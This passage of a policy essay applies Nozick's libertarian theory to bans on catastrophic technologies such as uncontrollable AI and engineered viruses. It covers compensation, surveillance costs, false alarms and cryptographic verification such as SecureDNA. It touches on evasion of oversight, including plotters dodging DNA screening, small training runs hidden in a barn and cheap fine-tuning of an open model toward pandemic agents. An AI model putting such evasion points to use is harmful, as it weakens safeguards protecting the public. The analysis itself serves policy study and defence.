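Another libertarian argument applies to stored weapons without changing Nozick's test. In *War, Peace, and the State*, the economist Murray Rothbard (1963) argued that nuclear weapons, unlike bows and rifles, cannot be used against aggressors without also killing innocent people, except perhaps in a vast area inhabited entirely by criminals. On this basis he condemned the existence of nuclear weapons as well as their use or threatened use. In a later passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, he also called for joint disarmament of bombers and missiles.

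An engineered virus is an even clearer case, since it spreads to people its user never aimed at. But Rothbard's principle also restricts defenders. He allowed no violence against innocent people even in self-defense, so Jones may chase a thief but may not fire into a crowd to stop him. Defenders may therefore stop the few people building a virus but may not harm the rest of the builders' community in the process. The principle also rules out threatening nuclear retaliation.

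Nozick thought people may sometimes use force against an innocent threat, such as a person thrown down a well at them. Well-meaning builders of a dangerous AI would also be innocent threats. He left open whether people may harm innocent bystanders if that is the only way to stop an attacker.

Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, turn Rothbard's argument into a general rule that people may own any weapon whose harm they can confine to aggressors. On Earth, that includes a bazooka but not a hydrogen bomb. Which weapons qualify depends on how crowded a place is. If 1,000 people lived evenly spread across Jupiter, each could keep an atom bomb in the basement, while in a world as crowded as a full phone booth, even a pistol might be illegal. Distance protects people much less from a virus, because travelers can carry it.

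The rule applies only to weapons. Block and Block exempt nuclear power stations and laboratories that study deadly viruses, although an accident at either could harm people who never accepted the risk. They point out that without this exemption, aircraft would be illegal too. The exemption would presumably cover an AI that its builders intend for peaceful use, which is the case where Nozick's test most clearly allows a ban. A framework could adopt both approaches, since Rothbard's argument applies to stored weapons and Nozick's to accidents.

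Fegley and Dominiak, in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, object that possessing a weapon does not become aggression just because neighbors feel threatened. Walter Block replied that an atom bomb in a city basement is a clear and present danger, and that keeping stolen goods or a kidnapped person is a crime even though the theft or the capture is over. Fegley and Dominiak answer in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control* (2025) that people violate rights only by acting, and that possession is not an act. They argue that the kidnapper acted when he locked the victim up, and that if keeping the victim were also an act, he would still be kidnapping while asleep, or even after his own death.

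This argument is weaker than it seems. Most people would say that a kidnapper wrongs the victim every day he fails to open the door. In any case, a community must build or buy a weapon before it can possess one, and that is an act. Fegley and Dominiak reply that acquiring a bomb is not yet an imminent attack, and they are right that fear alone does not prove danger. The other communities would need evidence of danger, such as a record of leaks or a plan of attack.

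They also argue that someone who puts a bomb on an empty planet keeps the right to it when others knowingly settle within range. No community on Earth can use this argument for an engineered virus, because the people the virus could reach already live here.

### Small risks that add up

Nozick's theory has the most trouble with risk that grows with the number of communities. Suppose that each of the 200 communities in the framework runs a project safe enough that nobody would have the right to stop it if it were the only one. Together, the projects may still create a risk that nobody should have to bear. Nozick grants that people could then forbid the combined risk, but he can't say who may decide which projects have to stop. In his theory, a group has only the rights that its members already had as individuals, and no individual has the right to make that choice.

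The communities could agree to allot a limited number of permits by lottery, and perhaps let the holders sell them. But each would do best to stay out and carry on while the others cut back. Nozick rejects the usual argument for making such a community join, which is that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it their share. In his example, your neighbors set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. Even if you enjoyed the first 138 days, he says, you are not obliged to give up a day of your own. This is convincing about entertainment but less so about risk, because a community that refuses to cut back adds to the danger as well as benefiting from the others' restraint.

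In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, Rabinowitz (1978) blames Nozick's habit of treating each risky act as an isolated event between two people. In ordinary life, everyone both creates risks and bears them, often from many people at once. Rabinowitz would instead adopt public rules about who may take which risks, and judge the rules by how close they come to an agreed result. People can't each publish and enforce their own rules, so this approach would also need principles, perhaps democratic ones, for deciding who does. He argues that even a minimal state could work this way.

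Rabinowitz has the better argument on this point, because combining individual rights of self-defense doesn't create a right to limit a total. But his solution gives the framework something like a legislature, in which the larger communities could set a limit that leaves room only for their own projects.

### If constraints give way to catastrophe

A simpler solution would be to say that side-constraints no longer hold when enough is at stake. Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether they do. People may defend themselves against a threat, so forbidding an AI project that might escape control does not require such an exception. The exception would matter for seizing a stored weapon that its owners have no plan to use, or for a strike that also kills people living around a laboratory.

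It is unclear how the exception would apply to a mere chance of catastrophe. A 1 percent chance of losing 199 communities is an expected loss of about two, and side-constraints are supposed to forbid sacrificing one innocent party to save two or three. If any chance at all were enough to trigger the exception, the constraints would protect hardly anyone, because a frightened community can describe almost any rival as a possible cause of catastrophe.

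Letting each community decide for itself when the exception applies would also bring back the unilateralist's curse, because the most easily alarmed of the 199 could attack an innocent neighbor. Leaving the exception out of the rules is safer, even if some imaginable emergency would justify breaking them.

### What the others would owe

Nozick thinks that people may have to compensate those they stop from doing something risky, even when they are entitled to forbid it. His example is an epileptic who wants to drive. Almost everyone else drives, and this person might have driven for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Those who forbid it for their own safety must make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer whose most profitable process they forbid because it is too dangerous,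 as long as the manufacturer has other ways to earn a living.

The compensation a community could claim for giving up advanced AI therefore depends on whether AI is more like driving or Russian roulette. If no community may train a superintelligence, none is disadvantaged relative to the others, and probably nobody owes compensation. If most communities use advanced AI and only a few may not, the case is more like driving. Nozick admits that such classifications are slippery, since Russian roulette can also be described as a dangerous way of having fun.

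Suppose each of the 200 communities has 5,000 members, who each earn $40,000 a year. In 199 of them, advanced AI raises incomes to $60,000. The last community has a riskier design that would have raised its members' incomes to $80,000 if nothing went wrong, but the others forbid it to use any advanced AI.

| What the others must make up for | Yearly payment to each member | Total per year | Cost to each person in the other 199 communities |
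|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the project resembles Russian roulette | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The disadvantage compared with other communities | $20,000 | $100 million | About $100 |
| Everything the project would have earned | $40,000 | $200 million | About $200 |

Nozick's principle supports the middle row if the community has no safe way of using advanced AI. The others could easily afford this. If the ban removes a 0.1 percent yearly chance that everyone dies, $100 a person comes to $100,000 for each life saved, and American regulators often accept costs of several million dollars per life.

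The cost rises quickly when the ban covers more communities. If half of the 200 have to give up advanced AI, fully compensating them for the disadvantage would cost each member of the other half $20,000, which is everything they gained. When people can't compensate others without becoming disadvantaged themselves, Nozick suggests they pay until the two sides are about equally well off. Here, each member of a community with AI would pay $10,000, and everyone would end up with $50,000. This gives the majority a good reason to keep the ban narrow.

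The others could also compensate the community in kind by giving it supervised access to a safe AI, much as they might pay for the epileptic's taxis. That could close most of the income gap. It would not satisfy a religious community that wanted its own AI to teach its children, and it is not obvious what compensation would make up for that loss of self-government.

Under Nozick's principle, those who impose the ban for their own safety must pay for it. If 50 of the 199 free-rode, each of the remaining 149 would pay about $134 instead of about $100. That increase would not end this ban, but a more expensive one might collapse as contributors dropped out.

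A community might also announce a dangerous project just to collect money for abandoning it. Nozick would give it nothing, because he compares such offers to blackmail, which leaves the buyers no better off than if the seller had left them alone. The motive would be hard to prove, but paying only for the disadvantage a ban causes also limits the gain from bluffing, since a successful bluff would earn a community no more than its neighbors already have.

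### Where the power to forbid would stop

Once the authority may forbid one project, communities will want to know what else it could forbid. It could ban only projects above a certain probability of catastrophe, only projects that could do enough harm, or only technologies on a list.

Nozick thought that almost any probability threshold would look arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary too, so this alone is not a serious objection. The bigger problem is that risks add up. If each project were allowed a risk of 0.1 percent a year, 200 communities could still create an 18 percent annual risk. If the limit applied to the total instead, each community's share would be about one in 200,000, too small to measure. That share would halve if another 200 communities gained the same capability, so a project could become illegal because of what other communities did.

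Multiplying the probability by the size of the harm leads to a different problem. The United States has about one road death a year for every 6,000 drivers. A limit on expected deaths that barely allowed people to drive would forbid anything with more than about a one in 50 trillion yearly chance of killing all eight billion people. Much ordinary biology research might exceed that limit.

Requiring the harm to exceed the benefit by a wide margin would do little to limit bans on capabilities that could kill everyone. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003) that the harms of private gun ownership would have to be at least several times greater than the benefits to justify a ban. This standard protects gun owners well, but suppose a medical AI would save 1,000 lives a year and a ban requires an expected harm five times as large. A one in 1.6 million yearly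 chance of killing all eight billion people would be enough, so whoever estimated that chance would in effect decide whether to ban the AI.

A list of forbidden technologies is easier to follow, because communities know in advance what they may not do. But people can stop just short of a listed item. Block and Block imagine a nuclear bomb whose trigger is kept a mile away, then a hundred yards, then a millimeter. Even a mile would hardly delay a determined person, but a ban on every component would cover copper and zinc. The only solution they find is to rely on context and the judgment of a reasonable person. Lists also go out of date. A ban on billion-dollar training runs would soon miss equally capable AIs, because training keeps getting cheaper.

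The standard of proof also matters. Block and Block quote a later work in which Rothbard puts the burden of proof on the accuser and asks for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody could prove to that standard that a particular AI will escape. But it may be quite possible to prove that its builders have no tested method of controlling it, and that is the relevant fact if creating the risk is itself the offense.

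The limits would work best if a ban had to satisfy several of them at once. The authority could forbid only activities on a published list, and list only those that could leave other communities no chance to respond. It would have to show that the danger came from the activity itself, either because it could cause a catastrophe by accident or because nobody could use the product without killing innocent people. These rules would allow bans on training a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control and on stockpiling a contagious weapon, but not on ordinary AI services or most vaccine research. Publishing a dangerous recipe would need its own rule, since the danger depends on what readers do with it and a ban would restrict speech. Every entry on the list should expire after a few years unless the authority proves its case again, because a new defense may have made the ban unnecessary.

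## How much surveillance prevention would require

A ban on a dangerous capability protects people only if someone can detect violations. For most laws, detecting them afterwards is good enough. States fail to prevent some murders, but the police catch many of the killers, and the threat of prison deters other people from killing. Neither is much help against an engineered virus, because the first successful attack might leave nobody alive to investigate, and the threat of prison doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual.

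Punishment afterwards can work when harm builds up slowly. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, so an authority can punish polluters later and tolerate a few who escape. When a single act could do irreparable harm, the authority has to detect it during preparation.

Whether surveillance can prevent a catastrophic attack depends on how long it takes to put the technology to destructive use, how visible the steps are, and whether observers can tell those steps apart from activity that nobody wants to forbid. Bostrom asks these questions about any such technology.

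The first question, how long the work takes, largely determines how often someone has to inspect. If building a weapon takes a month and an inspector makes one surprise visit a year, the visit has about an 8 percent chance of falling in that month. Monthly visits would catch every such project, provided the inspector recognizes the work. If the work takes an afternoon, only continuous monitoring is enough. "Easy nukes" is the worst case on all three counts, because a person can assemble the bomb quickly, at home, from glass, metal and a battery.

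### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes what surveillance might look like in such a world and calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which a jailer in a central tower could watch any prisoner at any time.

Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag would continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI would classify what the wearer's hands were doing and what objects were nearby. If something looked suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station would watch the feed and could ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People could take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide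 faces and names until they were needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors would watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways such a system could be used. He presents the Panopticon as a possibility and gives no overall verdict on whether anyone should build it. He claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a reason to develop this kind of capacity, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, though other considerations might outweigh it. The argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes.

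A Panopticon run by each community would not be enough to protect a framework. It could stop a lone member from making a virus, but not the community's own leaders, because the monitoring officers would work for them. Somebody outside each community would therefore have to watch its leaders too. Bostrom warns that stronger control at home might also make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively.

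### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom writes that if the cost of continuous surveillance fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and he doesn't break it down.

When he published the paper in 2019, the cost was below 1 percent of world GDP only if output was adjusted for differences in prices between countries. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), world output in 2019 was about $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so $140 for each of 7.8 billion people came to 1.2 percent. The IMF projects output of $126 trillion for 2026. At $140 for each of 8.3 billion people, the cost would be about $1.2 trillion, or 0.9 percent of output, and about half a percent after the price adjustment.

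AI prices allow a rough check on the $140. The March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* estimates the cost of having AI monitor all 100 million security cameras in the United States. At one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units of data that a model processes) per frame, and ten cents per million tokens, the total is about $30 billion a year, or about $315 per camera. The table applies the same prices to one tag per person.

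| What the system pays for | Yearly cost per person | Yearly total | Share of 2026 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, on Bostrom's assumption | $140 | $1.2 trillion | 0.9% |
| AI looking at one frame every ten seconds | $315 | $2.6 trillion | 2.1% |
| The same, if AI prices fall tenfold | $32 | $260 billion | 0.2% |
| AI looking at one frame every second | $3,150 | $26 trillion | 21% |

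The essay projects that the price of a given level of AI ability will fall tenfold every year. If it does, even a frame every second would cost about 0.2 percent of world output two years later. The tags, data storage, officers and police would cost extra, and they won't get cheaper nearly as fast. Still, the expense probably wouldn't stop a rich community from building a Panopticon. It could stop a poor one, because $140 is 14 percent of income for someone living on $1,000 a year. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself at $140, since it could nearly eliminate many kinds of ordinary crime.

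### How many attempts it would have to stop

The framework needs an extremely reliable prevention system. If each of the 200 communities has a 0.1 percent chance per year of attempting something catastrophic, they will make about 20 attempts in a century. A system that stopped 90 percent of them would let two through on average, leaving an 86 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Stopping 99 percent leaves an 18 percent chance. Holding the century's risk to 1 percent requires stopping about 99.95 percent of attempts.

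No single check is likely to be that good, but two independent checks that each catch about 98 percent of plots would be enough. For example, a supplier could screen orders for dangerous DNA while inspectors visit the laboratories that receive it. But a plotter who worked for the supplier and knew the inspectors' schedule might evade both.

Coverage matters as much as accuracy. If 199 communities had perfect surveillance and one had none, the one without it would still carry a risk of about 9.5 percent over the century, nearly ten times the target for the whole order.

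The requirement becomes much stricter if individuals can act alone. If one person in a million made one attempt, there would be 8,000 attempts worldwide, and only one attempt in about 800,000 could be allowed to succeed.

### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

A system that watches everyone for something very rare will mostly flag innocent people. If there were 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, a system with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would flag about 8 million innocent people. Even if it also found every plotter, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter it found.

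Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if that would prevent another attack. Keeping the ratio that low would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent, which would put around 800,000 innocent people in prison.

These rates apply to the whole period in which the system is looking for the 8,000. A system that screened everyone afresh each day and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of innocent people each time would flag about 31 percent of them at least once over a year. Keeping the yearly figure at 0.1 percent would require a daily error rate of about one in 365,000.

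Stopping nearly every plotter makes false alarms harder to avoid, because the watchers have to act on weaker signs. Suppose AI gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of plotters and innocent people follow bell curves of the same width. To catch 99.95 percent of plotters while flagging only 0.01 percent of innocent people, the two averages would have to be seven standard deviations apart. The average heights of men and women are only about two apart. Nobody should expect scores based on what people read, whom they know or how angry they sound to separate the groups that clearly. Scores based on something innocent people almost never do, such as ordering the DNA of a banned virus, might.

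The harm from a false alarm depends on how the authority responds. An officer who asks a gardener to hold a bag up to the camera does little harm. If the order followed the spirit of Nozick's principle of compensation and paid $1,000 to each of 8 million people it wrongly questioned, the cost would be about a dollar for every person on Earth. But side-constraints would presumably forbid jailing suspects when the authority knows that most of them are innocent. Bostrom mentions milder options, such as keeping people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment or requiring only people on a list to wear the tags.

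Flags are also useless if nobody follows them up. FinCEN, the American agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, receives about 4 million a year and reads almost none of them, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Immigration and customs agents search the same database about a million times a year. Some of those searches no doubt concern financial crime, but the database may have become more useful for looking people up than for giving warning. AI could read all 4 million reports, but it would then also generate far more leads about innocent people for somebody to act on.

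### A data center, a laboratory and a laptop

The Panopticon, or surveillance of everyone, is an answer to "easy nukes", weapons of mass destruction that individuals could make from readily available materials. Most technologies that a framework would ban leave clearer traces, which inspectors could look for without watching everybody.

A large data center is the easiest to find. One that draws 100 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes, and needs cooling equipment and many specialized chips. A training run there can take months. Inspectors could learn most of what they need from power companies, chip makers and the operator, without learning anything about how the rest of the community lives. They would still have to find out what the computers are doing, since a banned training run and a permitted one look the same from outside.

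This advantage may not last. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of six each year, a training run that takes 100 megawatts today would take about 13 kilowatts in five years. That is about as much power as ten or eleven homes use, and a community could hide such a run in a barn.

A modest laboratory is harder to find from outside, but it depends on trained people and outside supplies. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Authorities could also track important materials, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, require suppliers to know their customers, and license amateurs. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess whether employees with access to them are suitable. Bostrom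 argues that current rules focus on samples of microbes although information and technology are increasingly the greater concern, and that a bad actor can move to a country with laxer rules. The second problem would be extreme if 200 communities each set their own rules.

Watching fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, though not necessarily the number per plotter. Sotos found about 180,000 names on five or more papers about genetic techniques. A check with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 180 of them, compared with about 8 million people if everyone in the world were checked. If plotters are as rare among biologists as elsewhere, there would still be about 1,000 false alarms per plotter, but investigators could examine 180 cases carefully.

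Adapting a small AI model on ordinary hardware leaves hardly any outward signs. The researchers who made an open model more helpful with pandemic agents spent a few hundred dollars, and their electricity use would not have stood out. The content of the training data made the project dangerous. To detect such a project reliably, an authority would have to see what people keep on their computers and what they type. Bostrom notes that the Panopticon could do this without breaking encryption, because its cameras would see the screen.

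| Threat | Clues | Whom the authority would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Training run in a large data center | Electricity, cooling, chip purchases | Data center operators and their suppliers |
| Engineered virus from a modest laboratory | DNA orders, equipment, trained staff | Suppliers and some biologists at work |
| Small model adapted on ordinary hardware | Files and typing | Potentially anyone with a computer |
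| "Easy nukes" | Hands putting together common objects | Everyone, nearly all the time |

Monitoring a later stage of an attack can often replace intrusive surveillance. For example, someone who learns from a model how to make a virus still has to order DNA. Screening those orders would protect people about as well as reading everyone's files, as long as laboratories remain hard to hide. There is no such later stage if the model itself is the weapon, as with a cyberattack or a superintelligence small enough to run at home.

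Even narrow rules limit pluralism. Bostrom doubts that amateur biology is worth the risk and gives glow-in-the-dark house plants as an example of its benefits. Most communities would probably agree and give it up without noticing, but a community founded by amateur biologists would lose its reason to exist.

### Dissent and experiment under surveillance

Richards (2013), in *The Dangers of Surveillance*, argues that watching people while they read, think and talk discourages them from trying out new, controversial or deviant ideas. He thinks this surveillance is especially harmful because people are still making up their minds. He also argues that surveillance gives the watcher power over the watched, who may face blackmail, discrimination or prosecution for something unrelated to the surveillance's original purpose. He considers total surveillance illegitimate, even when the government does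 it openly.

There is some evidence for his first argument. According to one study, monthly traffic to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell by 30 percent after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Reading those articles was legal, and many readers may only have wanted to understand the news. But the fall in traffic could have other causes, such as fading interest in the subject.

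In a 2016 experiment, Facebook users saw an invented post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State. Reminding them of government surveillance did not by itself stop them from sharing opinions they thought most people disagreed with, but those who also believed the surveillance was justified became significantly less willing to share such opinions. The experiment tested only one post, but it is some evidence against the idea that public support would make a Panopticon harmless to dissent, because its supporters may be the first to stop voicing unpopular opinions.

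Historical cases show that governments can abuse surveillance even in a democracy with courts and a free press. In 1964 the FBI, which had been spying on Martin Luther King Jr., sent him a recording and an anonymous letter threatening to expose his private life. During the Second World War, the American government used census data, which people had provided for quite different reasons, to find Japanese Americans and intern them. Neither case shows how often surveillance leads to abuse.

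Bostrom expects similar harms. An intolerant majority could use the system to impose its views on all of life, and people with unusual lifestyles or beliefs could no longer find refuge in anonymity. Others might become bland and conventional because everything they did was recorded. This would undermine the case for a framework of many communities. Nozick defended the framework partly as a way to discover good ways of living, and people would discover fewer if they were afraid to be recorded trying something unusual.

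Some communities could not wear the tags without giving up part of their way of life. For example, members of a religious settlement that rejects electronics or forbids photographs would have to break its rules every day.

Others would suffer because outsiders misread what they do. In one version of the Panopticon, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each suspicious feed with the identities removed, and the feed goes to the authorities if at least ten viewers want an investigation. If each viewer has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless activity for a plot, the feed reaches the authorities about 3 percent of the time. If the activity is an unfamiliar ritual with smoke and powders, and each viewer has a 10 percent chance of misreading it, the feed reaches them 55 percent of the time. Doubling the chance of misreading thus makes the feed almost 20 times as likely to reach the authorities.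 With 200 communities, nearly all the viewers would be unfamiliar with the ritual.

Surveillance can also protect dissenters. In 2015 two gunmen killed 12 people at the French satirical newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*, which had published cartoons of Muhammad, and better detection of such plots would make it safer to offend people. Bostrom adds that less crime could mean milder punishments and more trust between strangers. These benefits are mostly reasons to watch people who show signs of planning violence, and much weaker reasons to record everybody else.

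### Before or after the alarm

Bostrom doubts that a community would have time to set up surveillance after a specific danger appears. A reliable Panopticon would take many years to build, but the warning could be very short. For example, a leading laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The authority might then have hours or days to act.

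International agreement is even slower. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and eliminating most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

The alternative is to build the system in advance and leave it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever seized the system could use it to control people immediately. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that worked only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when someone worse took office.

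Nobody knows the probability of either risk, but assumed numbers show how the two compare. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that, within 50 years, a discovery will devastate a world without such a system, and that the system would prevent this. If permanent tyranny is as bad as devastation, building the system early is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of someone seizing it is below about 0.2 percent. If devastation is five times as bad, the limit rises to about 1.4 percent. Someone who worries mainly about extinction may therefore accept a system that someone who worries mainly about tyranny would reject, even if they agree on the probabilities.

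Bostrom points out that refusing to build a surveillance system doesn't remove the risk of tyranny. A careful project in quiet times might prevent a reckless one that a frightened government would start after an attack. He also suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate.

Much of the surveillance capacity needed for prevention may develop without anyone planning it. Bostrom expects convenience, advertising and the wish to prevent crimes such as child abuse to make surveillance more intrusive. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* argues that the cameras and records already exist, and that until now governments have lacked only the staff to go through them. American agencies can obtain or buy a lot of personal data from companies without a warrant, although the Supreme Court restricted this for phone location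 records in 2018. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance, the government declared the company a supply chain risk. The essay praises the refusal but predicts that it will delay mass surveillance only briefly, because open models that can describe a camera feed will be available within a year or so of the best closed ones. After that, it argues, only the political expectation that a free country doesn't do this would prevent it.

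The timing problem is much less severe for narrow measures, because a tyrant would get less out of them. Someone who seized a register of large data centers would learn where the big computers are, and someone who seized a DNA supplier's records would learn which biologists ordered what, but neither would learn who goes to which church or who is organizing a strike. A framework can therefore set up such measures well before the need for them is certain. Bostrom recommends starting with partial solutions like these, but warns that they cover only some of the possible dangers and may be temporary. They would do nothing about a discovery like "easy nukes". A framework that stopped there would be relying for its survival on the assumption that no such discovery is coming, or that the warning will be longer than Bostrom fears.

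## Monitoring designed to reveal only forbidden activity

Garfinkel used the example of a bomb-sniffing dog in a 2018 talk to argue that technology could reduce the conflict between privacy and security, in arms agreements as well as in policing. A police officer who opens a bag to check for a bomb also sees everything else the owner is carrying. If an accurate dog sniffs the bag and stays quiet, the officer knows there is no bomb without learning what else is inside. A similar detector for laboratories and data centers would let communities prove that they were not building anything catastrophic while keeping the rest of their affairs private.

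### Control over who learns what

Nielsen calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance". He uses "beneficial" to mean that it would detect and suppress catastrophic risks but leave people at least as free as they are today, including free to pursue most science. "Provably" refers to mathematical proofs where they are possible and very strong practical safeguards where they aren't. He suggests it as an alternative to provably safe AI, which is little help if someone malicious builds an unsafe system. He has no design yet, but he is encouraged that many obvious improvements remain untried, because most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or competition.

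Computer scientists have a more technical version called structured transparency, a term that comes from the researcher Eric Drexler. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as structurally transparent to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who may learn what, when and for what use. Ordinary ways of sharing information do this badly. A driver's license proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the holder's name and address, which anyone who sees them can copy. A trusted overseer could look at everything and pass on only the relevant fact, but someone would then have to monitor the overseer.

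Cryptography can sometimes replace the overseer. Suppose the police know that one person robbed three banks. They would traditionally collect tens of thousands of phone records from nearby cell towers and look for a name that appears in the records for all three banks. Garfinkel describes a 2014 method that shows the police only the names that appear in all three sets of records.

Trask and colleagues list five requirements for a complete system. The people who process the information can't read it, and the people who receive the result can't use it to reconstruct the information. Recipients can confirm that the information is genuine and that the agreed calculation was done. Everyone concerned has a guarantee that nobody can quietly change the rules. They add that communities with different values will disagree about which information should go where. A framework needs these communities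 to agree about only one kind of information, evidence that a community is or isn't preparing a catastrophe.

Four mechanisms aim at this, and they are at very different stages of development.

| Mechanism | What it proves | What stays private | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted DNA screening | An order matches nothing on a list of hazards | The order and the list | Working system |
| Zero-knowledge warhead inspection | An object matches a reference warhead | The warhead's design | Laboratory tests |
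| Monitoring of AI clusters | Declared work accounts for a site's computation | Models, data and users' requests | Designs and tests of parts |
| Chips that enforce limits | The chips obeyed an agreed rule | Everything else the chips did | Designs |

### Screening DNA orders without reading them

A company that makes DNA to order has to know the sequence it is making. But it may not want to show its customers' trade secrets to whoever keeps the list of dangerous sequences, and the list's keeper can't publish the list without telling malicious people what to make. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, present SecureDNA, a free system that solves both problems. It works in four steps:

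1. The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces of 30 or 42 letters, and also translates it into pieces of protein.
2. The software disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several key servers. They scramble it with a secret key and send it back, and the software removes the disguise. The company now has a scrambled piece that it can't unscramble, and the key servers never saw the original.
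3. The company sends the scrambled pieces to a database of hazards scrambled with the same key, which looks for exact matches.
4. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", along with a signed and dated receipt that the company can use to prove it ran the check.

If scrambling didn't require a secret key, anyone could scramble every published genome and compare the results with an order. The designers therefore split the key among several servers so that scrambling requires, for example, any three of five. They also change the shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three servers at about the same time. The database receives the length of each order and, if there is a match, which scrambled entries it matched.

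Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have denied 0.41 percent of the genes. Every denied gene came from a close relative of a listed hazard, so none of the denials was a coincidence. They estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would be refused at first, and laboratories with permission to work on dangerous organisms can get an exemption. About $50,000 of central hardware could screen all the DNA the world makes for five years.

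Everyone still has to trust the company to run the check, since a dishonest one can skip it. In 2024, members of an industry association were voluntarily screening about 80 percent of the world's DNA orders. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) reports that SecureDNA's developers want laws to make screening universal. The paper also found weaknesses in how parts of the system confirm one another's identity and protect answers from alteration. These look like fixable engineering problems, but they show that privacy-preserving cryptography doesn't by itself make a system secure.

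The secret list also creates a political problem because, by design, nobody knows everything on it, so a community can't check that it contains only hazards. A hostile majority could add a sequence that one community needs for its crops, though that community would at least notice when a supplier refused its order. Garfinkel mentions a further safeguard, a cryptographic proof that a secret procedure has certain properties the public has approved.

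### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a physical version that uses neutrons and bubble detectors. Suppose a country presents nine objects for dismantling and claims that they are identical to a tenth, which inspectors picked from a deployed missile. A neutron beam passing through a warhead leaves a pattern of bubbles in the detectors behind it. This pattern would reveal the design, so the country loads the detectors in advance with the pattern's negative. If the object is genuine, the negative and the new bubbles add up to the same total everywhere, and the inspectors see only a uniform result that they could have predicted, whereas a fake produces a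 visible pattern.

A cheating owner could prepare a negative that matches the fake. To guard against this, the inspectors decide at random which detectors go with which object, including the reference. If all nine objects are fakes, the owner needs nine fake negatives and one real one, and there is a one in ten chance that the real one is paired with the reference. If there is also a 10 percent chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, the owner gets away with it 19 percent of the time. Over three rounds, that falls to 0.7 percent. Cheating also puts the owner's secrets at risk, because a mismatch produces a picture of the object.

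The researchers tested this on arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes, not on warheads. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) ran twenty laboratory trials of another imaging system and judged its alarm rates high enough to encourage compliance (*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*).

Other designs measure the secret data but display only part of the result, so both sides have to trust the electronics in between. Nobody can inspect millions of microscopic transistors for a hidden function. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) presents a circuit with no digital chips. It has about 500 parts, each large enough to X-ray or test individually, and only 15 carry the sensitive signal. Inspectors see only two neutron counts, which were enough to tell highly enriched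 uranium plates from depleted ones. The paper leaves open how to certify the parts and how to protect the rest of the equipment from tampering.

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that no treaty has used a system for confirming a warhead's identity. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

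These methods show that enemies can compare secrets without revealing them, but they prove only that an object is a warhead, provided the reference is genuine. A framework would usually need proof of absence, since a community accused of making an engineered virus has to prove that it has none. Mayhew and colleagues also point out that a small undetected violation matters more as the permitted number falls. Even one or two hidden warheads could be decisive when that number is zero, as it is from the start under a framework that bans a weapon outright.

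### Proving that no large training run took place

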